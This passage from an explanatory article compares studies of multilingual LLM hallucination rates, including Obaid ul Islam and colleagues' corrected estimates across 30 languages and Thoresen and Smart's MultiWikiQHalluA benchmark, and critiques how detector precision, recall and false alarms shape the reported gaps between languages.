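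Vectara breaks its results down by subject, difficulty and length, but neither it nor FACTS Grounding reports results by language. The examples each publishes are in English.

### Thirty languages and a correction

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimates hallucination rates in 30 languages for 11 open models. The models come from six families and have up to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions from Wikipedia articles in these languages, and the models answered them at length. A detector then compared each answer with the article and labelled every token.

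The researchers built the detector from an English dataset of about 30,000 answers with artificial errors. They machine-translated the dataset into all 30 languages and trained one Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the combined data. To measure the detector's accuracy, they had GPT-4 write new answers in each language and insert errors into them. People also labelled about 300 of these answers in each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

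The rate for a language is

$$\text{estimated rate} = \text{observed rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

where recall is the hit rate and precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the misses.

The models' average hallucination rates across languages ranged from 7% to 12%. Hebrew had the highest rate (16.81%) and Sindhi the lowest (5.83%), although Sindhi has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles. Rates did not correlate with a language's share of web text or the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens, but not a higher share of hallucinated tokens.

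The correction itself explains most of the difference between Hebrew and Sindhi. Dividing it out again gives a rough idea of what the detector flagged:

| Language | Precision | Recall | Correction factor | Estimated rate | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 83% | 33% | 2.5 | 16.8% | about 6.7% |
| Sindhi | 82% | 69% | 1.2 | 5.8% | about 4.9% |

The correction widens the gap from about 2 points to 11 because the detector found only a third of the errors GPT-4 inserted in Hebrew. The larger gap is right if the detector misses the models' own errors equally often, but if the Hebrew test set made the inserted errors unusually hard to find, the correction exaggerates the hallucination rate.

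A further problem is that precision depends on how common hallucinations are. In the example with two languages, suppose researchers measure precision on a test set in which half of the outputs are hallucinated. The first detector's precision and recall are then both 90%, so the correction leaves the estimate at 26%. In the second language, precision is 78% and recall is 70%, so the correction raises the estimate from 30% to 33%, further from the true 20%. The method is exact only if hallucinations are as common in the test set as in ordinary outputs.

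Hallucinations were probably much more common in this test set than in ordinary answers. In the five languages with human labels, annotators marked 5,777 hallucinated passages, almost four per answer. If 30% of the test tokens were hallucinated, an estimate based on the detector's average precision (88%) and recall (76%) would put a true rate of 5% in ordinary answers at about 9%. Hit and false-alarm rates would have been a safer basis for the estimate, since neither depends directly on how common hallucinations are.

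Obaid ul Islam and colleagues defend using GPT-4's labels by comparing the resulting estimates with those based on human labels. The two correlate at 0.83 across the five languages and three models. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because both sets of estimates start from the same counts of flagged tokens and differ only in the factor applied to each language. Switching to human labels lowers every German estimate by about 25% and raises every Turkish one by about 12%. If German and Turkish were both at 10%, they would move to 7.5% and 11.2%, a gap nearly as wide as the range between the best and worst models.

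The human labels aren't fully independent of GPT-4's either. Annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4 to take part. For the 50 answers that all five annotators for a language labelled, the researchers kept the labels of the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4.

### Four languages without a correction

Thoresen and Smart (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about smaller languages in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, uses questions whose answers appear word for word in a Wikipedia article. For each question, GPT-5 mini rewrote the correct answer as a plausible false one and marked the changes. The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each language on 4,000 questions, each with a correct and a false answer. They followed LettuceDetect, an existing method for training token-level detectors, and started from mmBERT-small, a multilingual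 model with 140 million parameters.

They released classifiers for 30 European languages and used four of them to test five models. Each cell gives the share of tokens flagged, followed by the share of answers with at least one flagged token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 3% / 7% | 9% / 17% | 17% / 52% | 36% / 60% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 1% / 2% | 3% / 4% | 8% / 12% | 17% / 26% |
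| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 8% / 13% | 20% / 27% |
| Cogito, 32 billion | 1% / 1% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 9% | 18% / 18% |
| Cogito, 70 billion | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 8% | 15% / 19% |

All five models have their lowest rates in English and their highest in Icelandic, with German and Danish in between. The less text exists in a language, the higher the rate. The five results aren't independent evidence of this pattern, because the same four classifiers produced all of them. A classifier that produces more false positives in Icelandic would raise every model's Icelandic rate.

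Thoresen and Smart didn't correct for this, and they warn that false alarms may inflate the rates in smaller languages. If a classifier's false-alarm rate is the same for every model, it can't exceed the lowest token rate in the table for that language: 1% in English, 3% in German, 7% in Danish and 15% in Icelandic. False alarms could therefore explain nearly all of the Icelandic rates for the four larger models, but at least 21 points of the smallest model's 36% must be hallucinations that the classifier caught. The evidence for a real hallucination problem in Icelandic is strong for the smallest model and weak for the others.

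False alarms could arise because correct answers in the training data always match the article's wording, so a classifier may learn to flag any word that isn't in the article. Icelandic nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, and a correct answer may need a form that the article doesn't contain. The published accuracy figures, about 90% of tokens in Danish and in German, wouldn't reveal this problem because they come from the same kind of artificial data and don't cover Icelandic.

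Models split words in rare languages into more tokens, and Thoresen and Smart suspect this could also inflate the token rate. But if every word were split into twice as many tokens, the share of flagged tokens would stay the same. The answer-level rate is affected more, because each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token and independent errors, a correct answer of 10 tokens is flagged about 10% of the time, and one of 20 tokens about 18% of the time.

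### Why the two studies disagree

German is the only language in both studies. Their other differences are just as large:

| | Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Thoresen and Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 30, without English | English, German, Danish, Icelandic |
| Task | long answers to open questions | short answers from a supplied article |
| Detector | one for all languages, 8 billion parameters | one per language, 140 million parameters |
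| Training data | English answers with GPT-4's errors, machine-translated | GPT-5 mini's false answers in each language |
| Unit | tokens | tokens and answers |
| Correction | precision and recall | none |

Each method's weaknesses make the result it produced more likely. Without a correction, a detector that works worse in small languages makes models look worse in those languages. An unreliable correction adds random differences between languages, which can hide a real trend. With 30 languages, even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation between −0.36 and 0.36.

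Obaid ul Islam and colleagues left out languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 wrote them too poorly to produce test data. If models hallucinate more in languages they handle poorly, the effect should appear in these languages. The questions also came from different articles in each language, so some languages may have had easier questions.

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, kept the subject matter fixed by asking six open models for biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. In one version, they translated every biography into English and compared it with the English Wikipedia page, so all the checking was in English. They found more hallucination in languages with less text on the web, which supports Thoresen and Smart. The task was closer to that of Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, because the models wrote without a source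 text.

FActScore could produce a gap between languages even if models were equally accurate in all of them. It splits a biography into single facts, has a language model check each one against a reference page, and reports the share supported. It also lowers the score of any biography with fewer than ten facts. Models tend to write less in languages they handle less well, so this penalty falls mostly on smaller languages, even if every fact is right. Translation errors would also lower a model's score.

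Direct human labels would give better evidence of hallucination rates than another detector could. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues paid about $4,600 to have people label model answers in five languages. At that rate, labelling 300 answers in each of 30 languages would cost around $27,000. The main obstacle may be keeping annotators rather than paying them, since many who passed the screening test left because the work was so demanding.

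### What the rates leave out

Hallucination rates for summaries and grounded answers apply only when the model is given a source text. People also ask language models questions without supplying a source, and the models that do best with one are not always the best without it. The FACTS suite includes a test of factual questions that models answer from memory. Across the 15 models in the suite's main table, the correlation between scores on this test and grounding scores is only about 0.33. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on grounding and 30.6% from memory, while o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%.

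Accuracy from memory isn't a hallucination rate either, because a model can decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and declined 1.4%, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. GPT-5 mini answered only 16.0% correctly but declined 67.6%, so it gave fewer wrong answers, about 16%.

Like human attribution ratings, these rates don't measure whether the source is right. When the model writes without seeing the source, gaps in the source can also distort the rate. Chataigner and colleagues translated Wikipedia pages about their 485 people into English and scored them against the English pages as if a model had written them. The English pages mostly scored 90% to 100% against themselves, which shows that the checker makes mistakes. Pages from other languages scored much lower. Wikipedia editions contain different facts and sometimes contradict each other, so the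 same biography can get a different hallucination rate depending on which edition is the source.

Answer-level rates, like yes/no ratings, treat serious and trivial errors alike. Counting tokens can even give trivial errors more weight, since a wrong drug dose may take up one token and a harmless aside may take up twenty. About 15% of the errors that GPT-4 inserted for Obaid ul Islam and colleagues were expressions of opinion. The researchers trained detectors to tell six types of error apart, but the main multilingual detector's F1 score for this task was only 30 to 52 out of 100 on human-labelled answers in the five languages. They judged that too low to estimate a separate rate for each type.
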